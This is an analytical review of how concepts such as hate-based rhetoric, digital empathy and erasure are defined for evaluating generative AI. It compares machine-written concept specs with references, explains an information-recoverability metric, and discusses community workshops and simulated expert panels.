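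Gerring considers "clarity" an unclear term because it can mean either coherence or differentiation. The worksheet keeps the term and bases its meaning largely on the work of another political scientist, Giovanni Sartori. His 1984 guidelines tell researchers to check that they have defined their key terms, that the definitions are unambiguous, and that the meaning stays the same throughout. Gerring objected that such rules are little more than common sense, because they do not explain how to recognise ambiguity. He preferred to treat definition as a series of trade-offs and to test each definition against its rivals. He argued that a definition of "justice" should be compared with other definitions of justice, since it would be pointless to fault it for being harder to apply than a definition of "chair". The worksheet's questions about completeness are close to this test.

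A third source is Hampton's *Categories, prototypes and exemplars* (2015), a chapter on the psychology of word meaning. Agarwal and colleagues take from it the idea that people use particular examples to understand a category's boundaries and the variation within it. A spec can use examples in the same way, as the zero-shot spec does for nationality with "Deport all Mexicans" and "I dislike spicy Mexican food".

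The philosophers Paul Egré and Cathal O'Madagain give a formal account of what makes a concept useful. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the account balances the number of properties in a definition against how much the definition covers. A definition of hate speech that required a slur would cover cases that closely resemble one another, but it would miss most hateful text. Dropping the requirement that the text concern a protected group would bring in ordinary insults that have little in common with the other cases. The worksheet includes this balance as a question for human judgement about what a definition gains or loses in descriptive power compared with its alternatives.

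In the last source, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which concerns how research influences policy, David Cash and colleagues argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they make it salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. In the worksheet, credibility mainly means provenance. Legitimacy, which concerns whether the work considers different people's perspectives, is scored only as part of salience. Combining the two can hide a problem, because a definition may suit a company's needs exactly while ignoring the people its chatbot demeans. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, draw on much of the same literature but treat legitimacy and salience as separate criteria.

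The worksheet has no test for parsimony. Gerring thought it should be possible to say what one is talking about without listing half a dozen attributes, yet no question on the worksheet penalizes a spec for being long. Annotators do need more detail from a spec than scholars need from a term. But each added slot value takes time to apply and creates another boundary to justify, and language models make slot values very easy to produce. The worksheet also has no separate test for familiarity. An evaluator might notice that a spec had drifted from what most people mean by "hate", but the only prompt to do so is a question about misunderstandings that stakeholders might have.

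### When the criteria conflict

One slot value in a digital empathy spec uses a regular expression (a text search pattern) as its cue for emotional support, looking for "here for you", "listen" or "understand". Computers will all apply the pattern identically, so it is easy to turn into a measurement. But it matches "I don't understand your question" and misses "I'm so sorry about your mother". Someone who read only the pattern would learn very little about what emotional support is.

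Gerring, borrowing from the nineteenth-century logician W. Stanley Jevons, holds that a thing should be defined by its important features, which are often not the easiest to observe. By that standard, the search pattern belongs in a measurement instrument, perhaps as one clue among several, and the spec should explain in words what counts as support.

Ease of measurement can still be a legitimate reason for choosing a definition. Gerring cites the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who defined "administrative reform" largely as hiring civil servants on merit. She conceded that this might not be the most important part of reform. But nearly every reform package included it, it varied only moderately between countries, and it was the easiest part to measure accurately. Gerring would fault her only if someone found a definition that did better overall, and he praises her for stating the drawbacks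 of her choice. To defend the search pattern in the same way, a team would have to show that supportive replies usually contain the pattern's words and that other replies usually don't.

Granularity can conflict with clarity too. The zero-shot spec for hate-based rhetoric has separate values for comparing people to animals and for comparing them to vermin or insects. The split could be useful, since people exterminate vermin. But rats are both animals and vermin, so when someone calls a group "rats", an annotator must decide whether to mark one value or both. A single value for all non-human creatures would avoid the problem but lose the distinction.

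The worksheet has no formula for combining the six scores, and a single total would hide these conflicts. A team that only wants to compare successive versions of one chatbot might accept a crude definition that annotators apply consistently. Whether the definition captures empathy matters much more if the team plans to announce that its chatbot is empathetic.

### Evidence of validity

Social scientists also have a more general set of tests, which they use to examine both definitions and the instruments built from them. Wallach and colleagues call these tests lenses, and Nguyen and colleagues turned several of them into guiding questions for workshops with members of the public. Applied to a definition, five of them come down to these questions:

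- Face validity: does the definition look reasonable?
- Content validity: does it reflect the most important aspects of the background concept?
- Substantive validity: does it include all the observable phenomena that belong to the concept, and only those?
- Structural validity: does the way it combines those phenomena match their relationship to the concept in theory?
- Consequential validity: what would happen if people used it?

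Substantive and structural validity are parts of content validity. Wallach and colleagues add a third part, contestedness, which concerns whether people dispute the concept's meaning. The worksheet covers contestedness and substantive validity under completeness.

Face validity is the easiest criterion to check and the most subjective. A colleague might see at once that a list of demeaning patterns omits slurs. The multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric could easily pass this kind of quick check, since it has seven plausible patterns and cites the United Nations. But it has no value for identity erasure, which is a failure of substantive validity that people are more likely to notice if they compare the spec with another definition or know the subject well.

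A concept spec has no rule for combining labels, so it gives an evaluator almost nothing to examine for structural validity, and the worksheet has no question about structural validity. A team could combine the labels with a poor rule of its own and ruin its measurement without lowering any of the spec's six scores.

Consequential validity requires the evaluator to look furthest beyond the text of the definition. Wallach and colleagues point out that choosing which groups to include gives the others less priority and may reinforce existing inequities. They also imagine a company using its measurements to suppress demeaning text. Its system might then withhold useful answers from members of those same groups who want advice on writing about their own lives. The worksheet includes a question about concerns particularly relevant to disadvantaged groups, which could reveal such a problem, but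 an evaluator would have to know how the company planned to use the results.

Evidence that a definition is valid in one setting does not automatically show that it is valid in another. Wallach and colleagues want teams to re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. For example, a team would need to re-examine a definition that worked well for posts on Gab before applying it to a chatbot's answers.

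### How well one spec predicts another

Two specs can draw the same distinction in different words. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, one spec has a value for a "veiled threat" and another has separate values for a hostile tone and an implicit style. If the texts labelled as veiled threats are reliably the ones that receive both of the other labels, the second spec preserves the distinction even though it never mentions threats. A reader comparing the two documents might miss this, but information recoverability can detect it from the labels.

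The calculation starts with a language model labeling every text in a collection under the first spec, called the source, and again under the second, called the target, marking each slot value 1 or 0. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for both rounds so that differences between annotators would not look like differences between specs.

The next step is to measure how uncertain each target label is before anyone looks at the source labels. If a label applies to a proportion p of the texts, its uncertainty is its entropy, H, measured in bits:

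H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A label that applies to half the texts has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. A label that applies to all of them or none has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to guess. A label that applies to 20% of texts has an entropy of −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues then try to predict the target label from the source labels using logistic regression, which gives each source label a weight, adds up the weights of the labels that apply, and converts the total into a probability. They divide the texts into as many as five parts, fit the model on all but one, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until every part has served as the test, so memorising the texts used for fitting doesn't raise the model's score.

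The error in these predictions is the cross-entropy, CE. For each text it is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and CE is the average over all texts. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 incurs an error of only 0.15 bits. If it gives the correct answer 0.2, the error is 2.32 bits. The score for the label is:

recoverability = 1 − CE/H

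Suppose CE is 0.45 bits for the label that applies to 20% of texts. Its recoverability is 1 − 0.45/0.722, or 0.38, so the source labels removed about 38% of the uncertainty. If the source labels were useless, the model could do no better than predict 20% for every text, which would give a cross-entropy of 0.722 and a score of 0. Perfect predictions would give a cross-entropy of 0 and a score of 1.

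To get one score for a whole spec, Agarwal and colleagues add up the cross-entropies of the target labels, divide by the sum of their entropies, and subtract the result from 1. Labels with higher entropy therefore count for more. A label that applies to 1% of texts has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so it gets about a ninth of the weight of a label that applies to 20%. The calculation leaves out the rarest labels because they have too few examples to test reliably. If explicit calls for murder were rare in the sample, two specs could disagree about them with little effect on the score.

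The choice of texts also affects the weights. For hate-based rhetoric, the researchers divided Gab posts into four bands by the share of human annotators who had called each post hateful, and took up to 500 from each. A simple random sample would probably have contained a different proportion of hateful posts, which would have changed the entropies.

### Why direction matters and a low score is not a fault

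Recoverability usually changes when the source and target are swapped. Suppose that, of 100 texts, 10 contain a hostile slur, 10 contain a slur that members of the group have reclaimed, and 80 contain no slur. A detailed spec labels hostile and reclaimed slurs separately, while a coarse spec has a single label for any slur. The detailed labels completely determine the coarse label, so an ideal predictor scores 1 when predicting the coarse label from the detailed ones.

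In the other direction, the coarse label narrows the hostile slurs down to 20 texts but doesn't show which 10 are hostile. The "hostile slur" label has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The predictor makes no error on the 80 texts without slurs and has even odds on the other 20, at 1 bit each, so the average is 0.2 bits. The score is 1 − 0.2/0.469, or 0.57, and it is the same for reclaimed slurs. A gap like this between the two directions suggests that one spec makes finer distinctions than the other.

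Neither number shows which spec is better. A team checking whether its chatbot demeans people needs to distinguish hostile slurs from reclaimed ones, but the coarse label may be enough for a team that wants to keep all slurs out of software for children. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign that two specs divide up a concept differently. An excellent definition would have low recoverability from a careless one, but it might also have low recoverability from an excellent one based on a different theory.

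Two specs that omit the same thing can still predict each other very well, so a high score does not prove that either is good. If neither has a label for identity erasure, for example, the omission cannot lower the score. Labels with different meanings might also predict each other because they often occur together. In a sample where most posts comparing immigrants to insects also called for their deportation, a label for the comparison and a label for the demand would help predict each other.

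Some low scores may come from unstable labelling. Agarwal and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the same texts, and its agreement with GPT-5.4 averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.59 to 0.68 for the hate-speech specs but only 0.40 to 0.48 for the digital empathy specs. If a model applies a vague value more or less arbitrarily, no source spec can predict its labels. This makes it harder to tell whether a low score for digital empathy reflects different ideas of empathy or just definitions that are difficult to apply.

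### Does a better spec lead to better measurements?

Neither tool answers this question. Evaluators can complete the worksheet without labelling any texts. Recoverability uses labels, but it compares them only with other labels made by the same model, not with anything outside the two specs. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether the specs improve annotations by people or models.

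Researchers could test a machine-written spec directly by giving it to one group of annotators, a careful human definition to a second and only the concept's name to a third, then having all three label the same outputs. Higher agreement within a group would be encouraging, but annotators applying a search pattern for emotional support would agree perfectly even if the pattern missed the concept. The researchers would therefore also need outside evidence that the labels captured the intended concept.

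Wallach and colleagues describe four ways to get such evidence, all of which require finished measurements. For demeaning text, a team could check that its results resemble those of a validated instrument for the same concept (convergent validity) and differ from measurements of text that is merely hostile (discriminant validity). It could also test whether the results support something known about demeaning text, such as that it is a common source of user complaints (hypothesis validity), and whether the results predict a related fact, such as which prompts mentioned the groups in question (predictive validity).

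A failure on any of these tests could come from the definition or from the instrument. To tell which, Wallach and colleagues suggest building a second instrument from the same definition, such as a trained classifier to compare with human annotators. If the classifier's results show the expected link with user complaints and the annotators' results do not, the annotation process is probably at fault. If neither shows the link, the team has reason to re-examine the definition.

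## How did the two pipelines perform in the first direct test?

Agarwal and colleagues applied both the worksheet and the recoverability calculation to six specs, three for hate-based rhetoric and three for digital empathy. The multi-agent systematiser's specs were no clearer or more measurable than those from a single prompt. Three of the four machine-written specs got the lowest possible score for clarity.

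### Six specs and two experts

Each pipeline produced one spec per concept. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues translated a published definition of each concept into the same format and called the result a reference spec.

The reference for hate-based rhetoric comes from the definition used to label the Gab posts. In *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022) built that definition from legal precedent, earlier labelling schemes, and work in psychology and sociology. At least three annotators then labelled each of 27,665 posts. As a concept spec, the definition has only one pattern and 13 slot values.

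The empathy reference comes from *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people experience chatbots. The researchers collected the components of empathy named in earlier work, and two members of the team sorted these into clusters. They ended up with seven dimensions, including whether a chatbot recognises the user's feelings, shows curiosity and remembers earlier exchanges. The reference spec grades each dimension from "very poor" to "very good".

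One expert scored the three hate-speech specs and another scored the three empathy specs. Each spent about 15 hours, and both are co-authors of the study. The zero-shot specs have no scores for provenance, completeness or salience.

| Attribute (scored 1 to 5) | Hate-based rhetoric | Digital empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | All three specs 1 | Zero-shot 4, multi-agent 1 |
| Operationalisability | Zero-shot and multi-agent equal, both above the reference | Zero-shot and multi-agent similar |
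| Granularity | Zero-shot and multi-agent equal, both above the reference | Zero-shot and multi-agent similar |
| Provenance | Multi-agent 3, reference 4 | Multi-agent 2, reference 5 |
| Completeness | Multi-agent 4, reference 4 | Multi-agent 4, reference 4 |
| Salience | Multi-agent 4, reference 2 | Multi-agent 4, reference 4 |
| Average of provenance, completeness and salience | Multi-agent 3.7, reference 3.3 | Multi-agent 3.3, reference 4.3 |

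For hate-based rhetoric, the multi-agent pipeline has the higher average only because it scores higher on salience. It scores lower than the reference on provenance and the same on completeness. Kennedy and colleagues wrote the reference definition for posts on a social network, which may be why it seemed less relevant to evaluating a chatbot. If so, its lower salience score is weak evidence about how well people define concepts. For digital empathy, the reference has the higher average only because of its provenance score.

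Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the two pipelines wrote hate-speech specs of comparable quality. But this comparison omits broader coverage, the multi-agent pipeline's most visible gain. The worksheet assesses coverage under completeness, which the expert could not score for the zero-shot spec. A spec with three patterns could therefore score the same as one with seven, even if the shorter spec missed much of the concept.

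A clarity score of 1 means that a spec has multiple unresolved flaws, so the three hate-speech specs could differ a good deal and still share the lowest score. The two experts may also have applied the scale differently. The zero-shot empathy spec scored a 4, which, read literally, requires a spec's writers to recommend revisions for its unclear parts. The spec contains no recommendations, so its expert apparently used 4 to mean "good, with some flaws". The expert on hate-based rhetoric may have been stricter, so we can't safely conclude that o3 defines empathy more clearly than hate. The gap between the two empathy specs is better evidence, because the same person scored both.

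### Contradictions inside the specs

Agarwal and colleagues identify internal inconsistency as the main failure of the machine-written specs. In the multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric, the definition of a protected characteristic includes language, but the slot for target groups has no value for it. The slot does have values covering migration status and social class, which are missing from the definition. An annotator reading a text that mocks speakers of a minority language would have no label for the group, even though it qualifies as a target. The team's report on which groups its chatbot attacks would then omit this group.

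Other values are circular or overlap. The spec defines race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race or ethnicity", which doesn't help an annotator with doubtful cases. Non-binary people appear under both gender and gender identity, with no rule for choosing between them. The spec lists four supposedly inferior traits: low intelligence, moral corruption, a criminal nature, and disease or pollution. The expert review noted that claims that a group is physically or aesthetically inferior fit none of the four. A team could still use the slot for most texts, but its annotators would have to decide the rest for themselves.

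The multi-agent spec for digital empathy has a different problem. Many of its definitions are rules that a computer could apply, but some of the rules don't work. One pattern tests whether a chatbot matches the user's style, and it counts a reply as a mismatch only if it is two or more levels away from the user's message. But formality has only two levels, formal and informal, so a reply can never be a mismatch on formality, even if it answers slang in formal legal language.

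Another slot value is meant to detect indirect expressions of regret. Its definition lists "my mistake", "I misunderstood" and "didn't mean", but its regular expression matches only "my mistake" or "misunderstood". A program using it would count "You misunderstood me" as regret and miss "I didn't mean that".

The same spec gives two rules for deciding whether advice is tailored to the user. In its key terms, advice is highly tailored if it scores at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 means it refers to the user's context. In the slot value, one noun phrase copied from the user's last message is enough. Advice that repeated the word "exam" and was otherwise generic would pass the second rule but might fail the first, so two annotators could follow the spec faithfully and still disagree.

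These faults help explain why a spec full of precise rules scored 1 for clarity. The zero-shot empathy spec mostly describes its values in ordinary words, such as "statements showing sorrow for the user's hardship". The expert who reviewed it found it relatively clear but too coarse.

The reference specs also had faults. The hate-speech reference describes explicit rhetoric as "unambiguous in its potential to be hateful", which is too broad to separate one case from another. The empathy reference doesn't define any of its five grades, so annotators must decide for themselves where "good" ends and "very good" begins.

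Agarwal and colleagues found mismatches between a slot's definition and its values only in the machine-written specs, and they suspect the cause is the inconsistency of language models. That is plausible, but the references also left less room for mismatches. The hate-speech reference, for example, defines its slot for target groups only as the types of groups that hateful rhetoric targets, which is so vague that hardly any list of groups could conflict with it.

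### Thin sources and long logs

The multi-agent pipeline scored below the reference for both concepts on only one attribute, provenance. The experts thought its research reports presented fewer theories and academic citations than one would expect, and that the cited sources were not always relevant or substantial. This matters for the whole pipeline because the later stages build on these reports.

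The experts were more positive about the logs of the simulated discussions. Both found more theory there than in the research reports, and one thought the finished spec was well grounded in the log. But the logs were too long for either expert to check in full.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless see the record as the main advantage of the multi-agent pipeline, since it lets people audit how a definition came about. A full audit is possible but not yet practical. Readers can search the record for the answer to a specific question, but they have to trust most of it when judging whether the whole process was sound. An index linking each slot value to the passage that introduced it would make the record much easier to use.

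### How well the specs predicted one another

For the recoverability test, GPT-5.4 labelled 2,000 Gab posts under each of the three hate-speech specs. It also labelled 764 chatbot replies under each of the three empathy specs, reading each reply with the conversation before it. The replies came from the SENSE-7 dataset, in which 109 office workers talked with general-purpose chatbots and rated the empathy they received. Agarwal and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of replies from conversations with poor, neutral and good ratings.

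Each figure below is the share of uncertainty about the target spec's labels that the source spec's labels removed.

| Concept | Source spec | Target: zero-shot | Target: multi-agent | Target: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric | Zero-shot | – | 0.391 | 0.345 |
| Hate-based rhetoric | Multi-agent | 0.505 | – | 0.358 |
| Hate-based rhetoric | Reference | 0.432 | 0.372 | – |
| Digital empathy | Zero-shot | – | 0.317 | 0.162 |
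| Digital empathy | Multi-agent | 0.277 | – | 0.172 |
| Digital empathy | Reference | 0.124 | 0.138 | – |

Even in the best case, about half the uncertainty remained. A company that replaced one of these specs with another would be measuring something noticeably different under the same name, "hate-based rhetoric".

For hate-based rhetoric, the other specs' labels predicted the zero-shot labels better than the zero-shot labels predicted theirs. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the zero-shot spec makes coarser distinctions than the other two. That fits the multi-agent spec, which has more than three times as many slot values, but it fits the reference less well, since the reference has only 13 values to the zero-shot spec's 34. Coverage may explain the reference result better. The reference includes ideology and political identification among its target groups, while neither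 machine-written spec lists them. Labels that leave out politics will be poor predictors of labels that include it, especially on posts from a network known for political extremism.

The moderate scores for hate-based rhetoric may also overstate how closely the specs match on hate. More than half the slot values in each spec name target groups: 18 of 34 in the zero-shot spec, 63 of 116 in the multi-agent spec and 8 of 13 in the reference. Two specs could differ on which statements are hateful, and labels from one could still predict the other's labels for religion or gender. Scoring target groups and kinds of hate separately would show how much of the agreement concerns hate itself.

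The empathy scores were lower, particularly those involving the reference. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the reference's structure, which grades how well a chatbot does on each dimension, whereas the machine-written specs record which kinds of supportive behaviour occur. Recording that a chatbot offered a breathing exercise, for example, doesn't show whether the offer was a good one. The machine-written specs also share a list of emotions, including sadness, anger, frustration and joy, that the reference lacks. o3 wrote both specs, so their similarity is not independent evidence that this is the right way to divide up empathy.

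### How reliable the labels were

These comparisons depend on labels from a single model, GPT-5.4. On the hate-speech specs, its agreement with DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 0.59 to 0.68 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. That looks high next to the kappa of 0.28 that *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), a study of how to model annotator disagreement, reports for the human annotators who labeled the Gab posts as hateful or non-hateful. Those annotators agreed unanimously on 75% of posts, but fewer than one post in ten was hateful, so much of that unanimity would have happened by chance.

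The two figures do not allow a fair comparison of models with people, because the models labelled many detailed slot values instead of one broad category and their sample contained a much larger share of hateful posts. Agarwal and colleagues also pooled all the slot values before calculating kappa, which can raise it. Suppose two annotators guess at random, each marking one value on 50% of texts and another on 2%. They will agree on 50% of judgements for the first value and about 96% for the second, for an average of 73.0%. Pooled kappa calculates chance agreement as if each value were marked on 26% of texts, which gives 61.5%. The resulting kappa is (0.730 − 0.615)/(1 − 0.615), or 0.30, even though both annotators were guessing. Part of the reported agreement could therefore come from both models applying some labels often and others rarely.

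For empathy, it is also unclear whose judgement should count. Suh and colleagues asked the users themselves to rate the replies because they regard empathy as something the user perceives. They found that the ratings were highly individual and depended on expectations that the conversation did not always reveal. A language model that predicted the ratings on a five-point scale was right 48.7% of the time, and its predictions correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.369. GPT-5.4 also judged from outside the conversation when it applied the empathy specs.

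Both datasets contain human ratings that could have provided an outside check, but Agarwal and colleagues used them only to select the texts. They could have used the same method to test how well each empathy spec's labels predict what users reported. A spec that predicted those reports well would have some claim to capture empathy as users experience it. The equivalent test on Gab would be less neutral, because the Gab annotators worked from the definition behind the reference spec.

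### Whether the comparison was fair

The study can't show that language models define concepts better than people do. The people behind the two references were not writing concept specs, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against taking the references' lower scores as evidence that they are inferior. They describe each reference as a lower bound, meaning the least that a faithful reader could recover from the published material. Translating a reference into a spec can also create faults. For example, a user who rates a reply "good" or "very good" is reporting an experience and doesn't need a definition of each grade, but the lack of definitions becomes a defect when those grades become slot values for an outside annotator.

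The worksheet further biases the comparison in the pipelines' favour, because its criteria guided both pipelines but not the people who wrote the references. The machine-written hate-speech specifications did better than their reference on operationalisability and granularity, two qualities the pipelines had instructions to produce.

The same bias makes the pipelines' failures more convincing. The multi-agent systematiser had an agent that applied the clarity criteria and further rounds to fix the problems it found, but its specs still scored 1 for clarity on both concepts. A team therefore shouldn't substitute a model's review of a spec for a person's, at least with a model of o3's ability.

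Only one expert scored each concept, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. This is a greater weakness than the choice of experts. The two were co-authors with an interest in the success of their own method, but they gave its products some very low marks. Each pipeline also supplied only one spec per concept. Language models can produce quite different answers to the same prompt, so a second run might have reversed the result for empathy. Agarwal and colleagues call for a larger pool of outside experts and for involving affected people. A stronger test would also include several runs of each pipeline and a human team writing in the same format with the same worksheet.

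### Newer models

Models newer than o3 might well avoid errors such as requiring a two-level difference on a scale with only two levels. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the expert scoring with a newer model.

The closest follow-up is *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft tool that audits AI systems from a written measurement specification. The tool uses the approach of Agarwal and colleagues, several of whom also worked on it. In the main example, GPT-5.5 drafted a definition of conversational deception without searching the web, so the process was closer to the zero-shot systematiser than to the multi-agent one. The pipeline also records the alternatives the model discarded, which keeps some of the history that the original zero-shot version lost.

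In preliminary tests, Fogliato and colleagues found that the draft depended considerably on the model. Grok-4.3 and Kimi-2.6 found few patterns and covered the concept narrowly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave richer definitions but sometimes divided the concept in idiosyncratic ways. These observations are brief and lack worksheet scores, but they suggest that newer models still differ in what they include in a definition. A team that tries only one model could mistake that model's tendencies for the structure of the concept.

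Fogliato and colleagues also had people inspect and edit the draft before any measurement began. They describe, for example, merging patterns that differ in theory but look the same in practice. A transcript rarely shows whether a chatbot invented a source or misrepresented a real one, so a single criterion can cover both. For deception, they refined GPT-5.5's draft by hand into ten criteria, so readers can't tell from the published version how many contradictions the original draft contained.

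## Can simulated experts replace real experts and affected people?

In the discussion about hate-based rhetoric, a simulated community advocate raised identity erasure, but no real advocate took part. Whether that matters depends on the panel's purpose. A panel of real people can identify forms of a concept that its drafters would miss, show what experts in a field think, and make a definition more legitimate by giving the people it affects some say in it. A simulated panel might do one of these well and another badly.

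### What 23 people made of "erasure"

Corvi and colleagues wrote a detailed definition of erasure from linguistic theory, and Nguyen and colleagues later took it to members of the public. The definition describes erasure as "speech that invokes within-hierarchy similarity to disempower one or more social groups" and that strengthens a harmful social hierarchy. That is, the speaker weakens a group by hiding real differences. Six of the definition's twelve patterns involve denying differences in need or treatment, for example by playing down a group's suffering or refusing to accommodate the group. The other six include treating two groups as the same, denying that a group exists, and shutting a group out.

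Nguyen and colleagues ran six two-hour workshops in New York City with 23 adults. Participants first saw a few examples of erasure, without the word, and described similar experiences of their own. They then heard the word, defined it and wrote further examples. Next they sorted prepared sentences into erasure, other harmful speech and harmless speech. The researchers handed out the definition by Corvi and colleagues only after the sorting. The workshops ended with longer scenarios about AI systems.

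The participants' accounts supported the core of the definition. They described erasure as something that happens to groups and reinforces their disadvantage, and many of their examples fitted the patterns. One participant had identified as Taiwanese and was told, "you're a Chinese guy". Another cited a study that blamed poverty on the choices of single Black mothers, which fits the pattern of shifting responsibility for a harm onto its victims.

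Participants offered no examples for six of the twelve patterns, including calls for exclusion and refusals of accommodation. They agreed that these patterns belonged when they read them on the handout. This agreement is weaker evidence than the unprompted examples, because people who saw the finished definition tended to say it looked reasonable.

They were less comfortable with its boundaries. Many doubted that a dominant group could be a target, and they often labelled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not erasure, even though it closely matches one of the listed examples, "No [social group] allowed". The definition requires a harmful hierarchy but doesn't specify which hierarchies count, so annotators have to decide.

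Participants also asked whether it matters who is speaking. After reading "What have rich people contributed to the world anyway?", one asked, "Who can do the erasing?", since the speaker was obviously not rich. A chatbot has no place in the social hierarchy. Some participants thought this made its words more serious, because people may treat them as the voice of a company. One contrasted Google's old lists of other people's pages with the summaries it now writes itself, and held Google responsible for the summaries.

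A third dispute was about whether exclusion is always erasure. Participants judged that "This event is limited to women only" excludes people without erasing them. They changed their verdict when the statement continued with an instruction for trans women to make their own spaces "instead of invading ours", because this denied that trans women are women. Corvi and colleagues, however, list denying access as a pattern of erasure in its own right. To match the participants' view, an editor would have to add a condition to that pattern, such as that the exclusion denies a group recognition or strengthens a harmful hierarchy.

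The workshops also revealed forms of erasure that the definition doesn't cover. In one scenario, an AI system wrote about heterosexual couples whenever users asked for a love story. A participant said that if it still made the same assumption after 100 prompts, "that would be erasure". No single story would count as erasure, so an annotator who labels outputs one at a time would report a rate of zero. To detect the problem, a team would have to compare the share of heterosexual couples across many stories with an expected share, and people would disagree about the right share too. Concept specs have the same limitation when their patterns describe single outputs.

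Another gap was the failure to credit a culture for what it created. One participant described companies repackaging mahjong for white customers and selling it as an original invention. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding this to the definition. Another suggestion was that using labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erases people by dismissing them without listening to them. The researchers were more cautious about this and left the question open, because the labels refer to political positions rather than marginalised groups. Proposals from real participants therefore need to be evaluated before they are adopted, as a model's do.

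Only 23 people took part. Seventeen were aged 25 to 34, 13 identified as Asian, and the group leaned liberal. People with other politics might well have drawn different boundaries. Nguyen and colleagues also did not build a measurement instrument, so they can't say whether the suggested changes would improve measurements. The participants did find gaps in careful expert work, but we don't know whether a simulated panel would have missed them, because the study didn't ask a language model to criticise the same definition.

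### Rubrics written with the people concerned

A second project did include a comparison with a model. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, studied what makes an AI-generated picture of a cultural object appropriate. They worked with 27 people from three communities and chose two objects for each:

- ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, who discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch
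- nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum
- eight people from the neighbouring state of Kerala, who discussed the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat

In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at generated images and real photographs, or heard descriptions of them. They said which ones they would accept as a public representation of the object and why, then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these comments into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet every criterion to pass.

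Participants in all three communities asked whether the object would work and whether anyone could mistake it for something else. The guide cane rubric rules out crooked handles and wooden walking sticks, for example. Blind participants explained that walking sticks mostly belong to sighted people, so a picture that shows one in place of a guide cane leaves out a part of blind people's lives.

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o write rubrics for the six objects without help from the communities. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree overlapped substantially with the one from Kerala. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required "a display for visual feedback", which blind users can't use. Its rubric for the Mridangam omitted the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone.

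Newer models probably know more about braille notetakers than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but better knowledge would not settle how to depict them. Real notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, so a picture of either is accurate. The blind participants consistently preferred the braille keyboard, partly because it supported their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. A model might predict that preference, but how to represent blind people would still be their choice.

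Participants disagreed about the appropriateness of a third of the workshop images. They also disagreed about whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, so the researchers left the tape out of the rubric. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the agreed criteria can favour the dominant view within a community. They also recruited through their own networks, and they don't claim that eight people can represent Kerala.

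A model can also misapply a rubric and lose the knowledge people put into it. GPT-4o scored 300 new images with the community rubrics, and its verdicts matched a researcher's on 78% to 88% of them, depending on the object. Most of the images were bad, so for five of the six objects, a program that rejected every image would have matched the researcher at least as often. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time about whether a picture showed a valid arrangement of braille dots.

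### Can a model predict what experts will conclude?

Some results suggest that simulated experts can replace real ones. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) tested how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched experts on health questions. They took statements from six published sources of expert consensus, on subjects such as concussion and high blood pressure, and told Gemini to use only evidence from before those sources appeared. Their figures conflict. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 items (95%) in the results section but on 84% of 32 items in the discussion, and they list 53 items in the appendix.

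Whichever figure is right, the test was easy. The experts had agreed with 52 of the 53 statements in the appendix, many of them uncontroversial, such as the advice to avoid bed rest for back pain. A program that always answered "agree" would have matched the experts on all 52. Gemini matched them on 50 and gave a neutral rating to the one statement that had divided them. It may also have learned some of the published conclusions in training, and telling it to ignore later evidence can't undo that.

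Speed and Metwally then gave 20 statements about insomnia to six new sleep specialists. Gemini's rating fell on the same side as the majority's for 19 of them. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping drug. The specialists gave mixed ratings and worried about the lack of long-term data, while Gemini endorsed the drugs without reservation. Of the 20 statements, this one is the closest to a contested concept, because informed people disagreed about it.

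The specialists and Gemini differed more in their reasons than in their ratings. The specialists drew on their experience with patients, what was practical, and how advice should change during treatment. Gemini's reasons included none of these. Speed and Metwally, who did the research at Google, recommend using the model to support a small panel of senior experts, not to replace it.

Lorenz and Fritz asked their simulated panels harder questions, and the results were often good. In one comparison, two panels of human experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would develop working malware, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A panel of GPT-5.1 personas came within 5.0 points of one of the human panels, although a panel of Claude Opus 4.1 personas was 12.8 points away from that same panel.

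The simulated panels did worse where the evidence left more room for judgement. They diverged from human experts on open-ended counts, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack, and on some long-range forecasts. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels put the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise at about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120.

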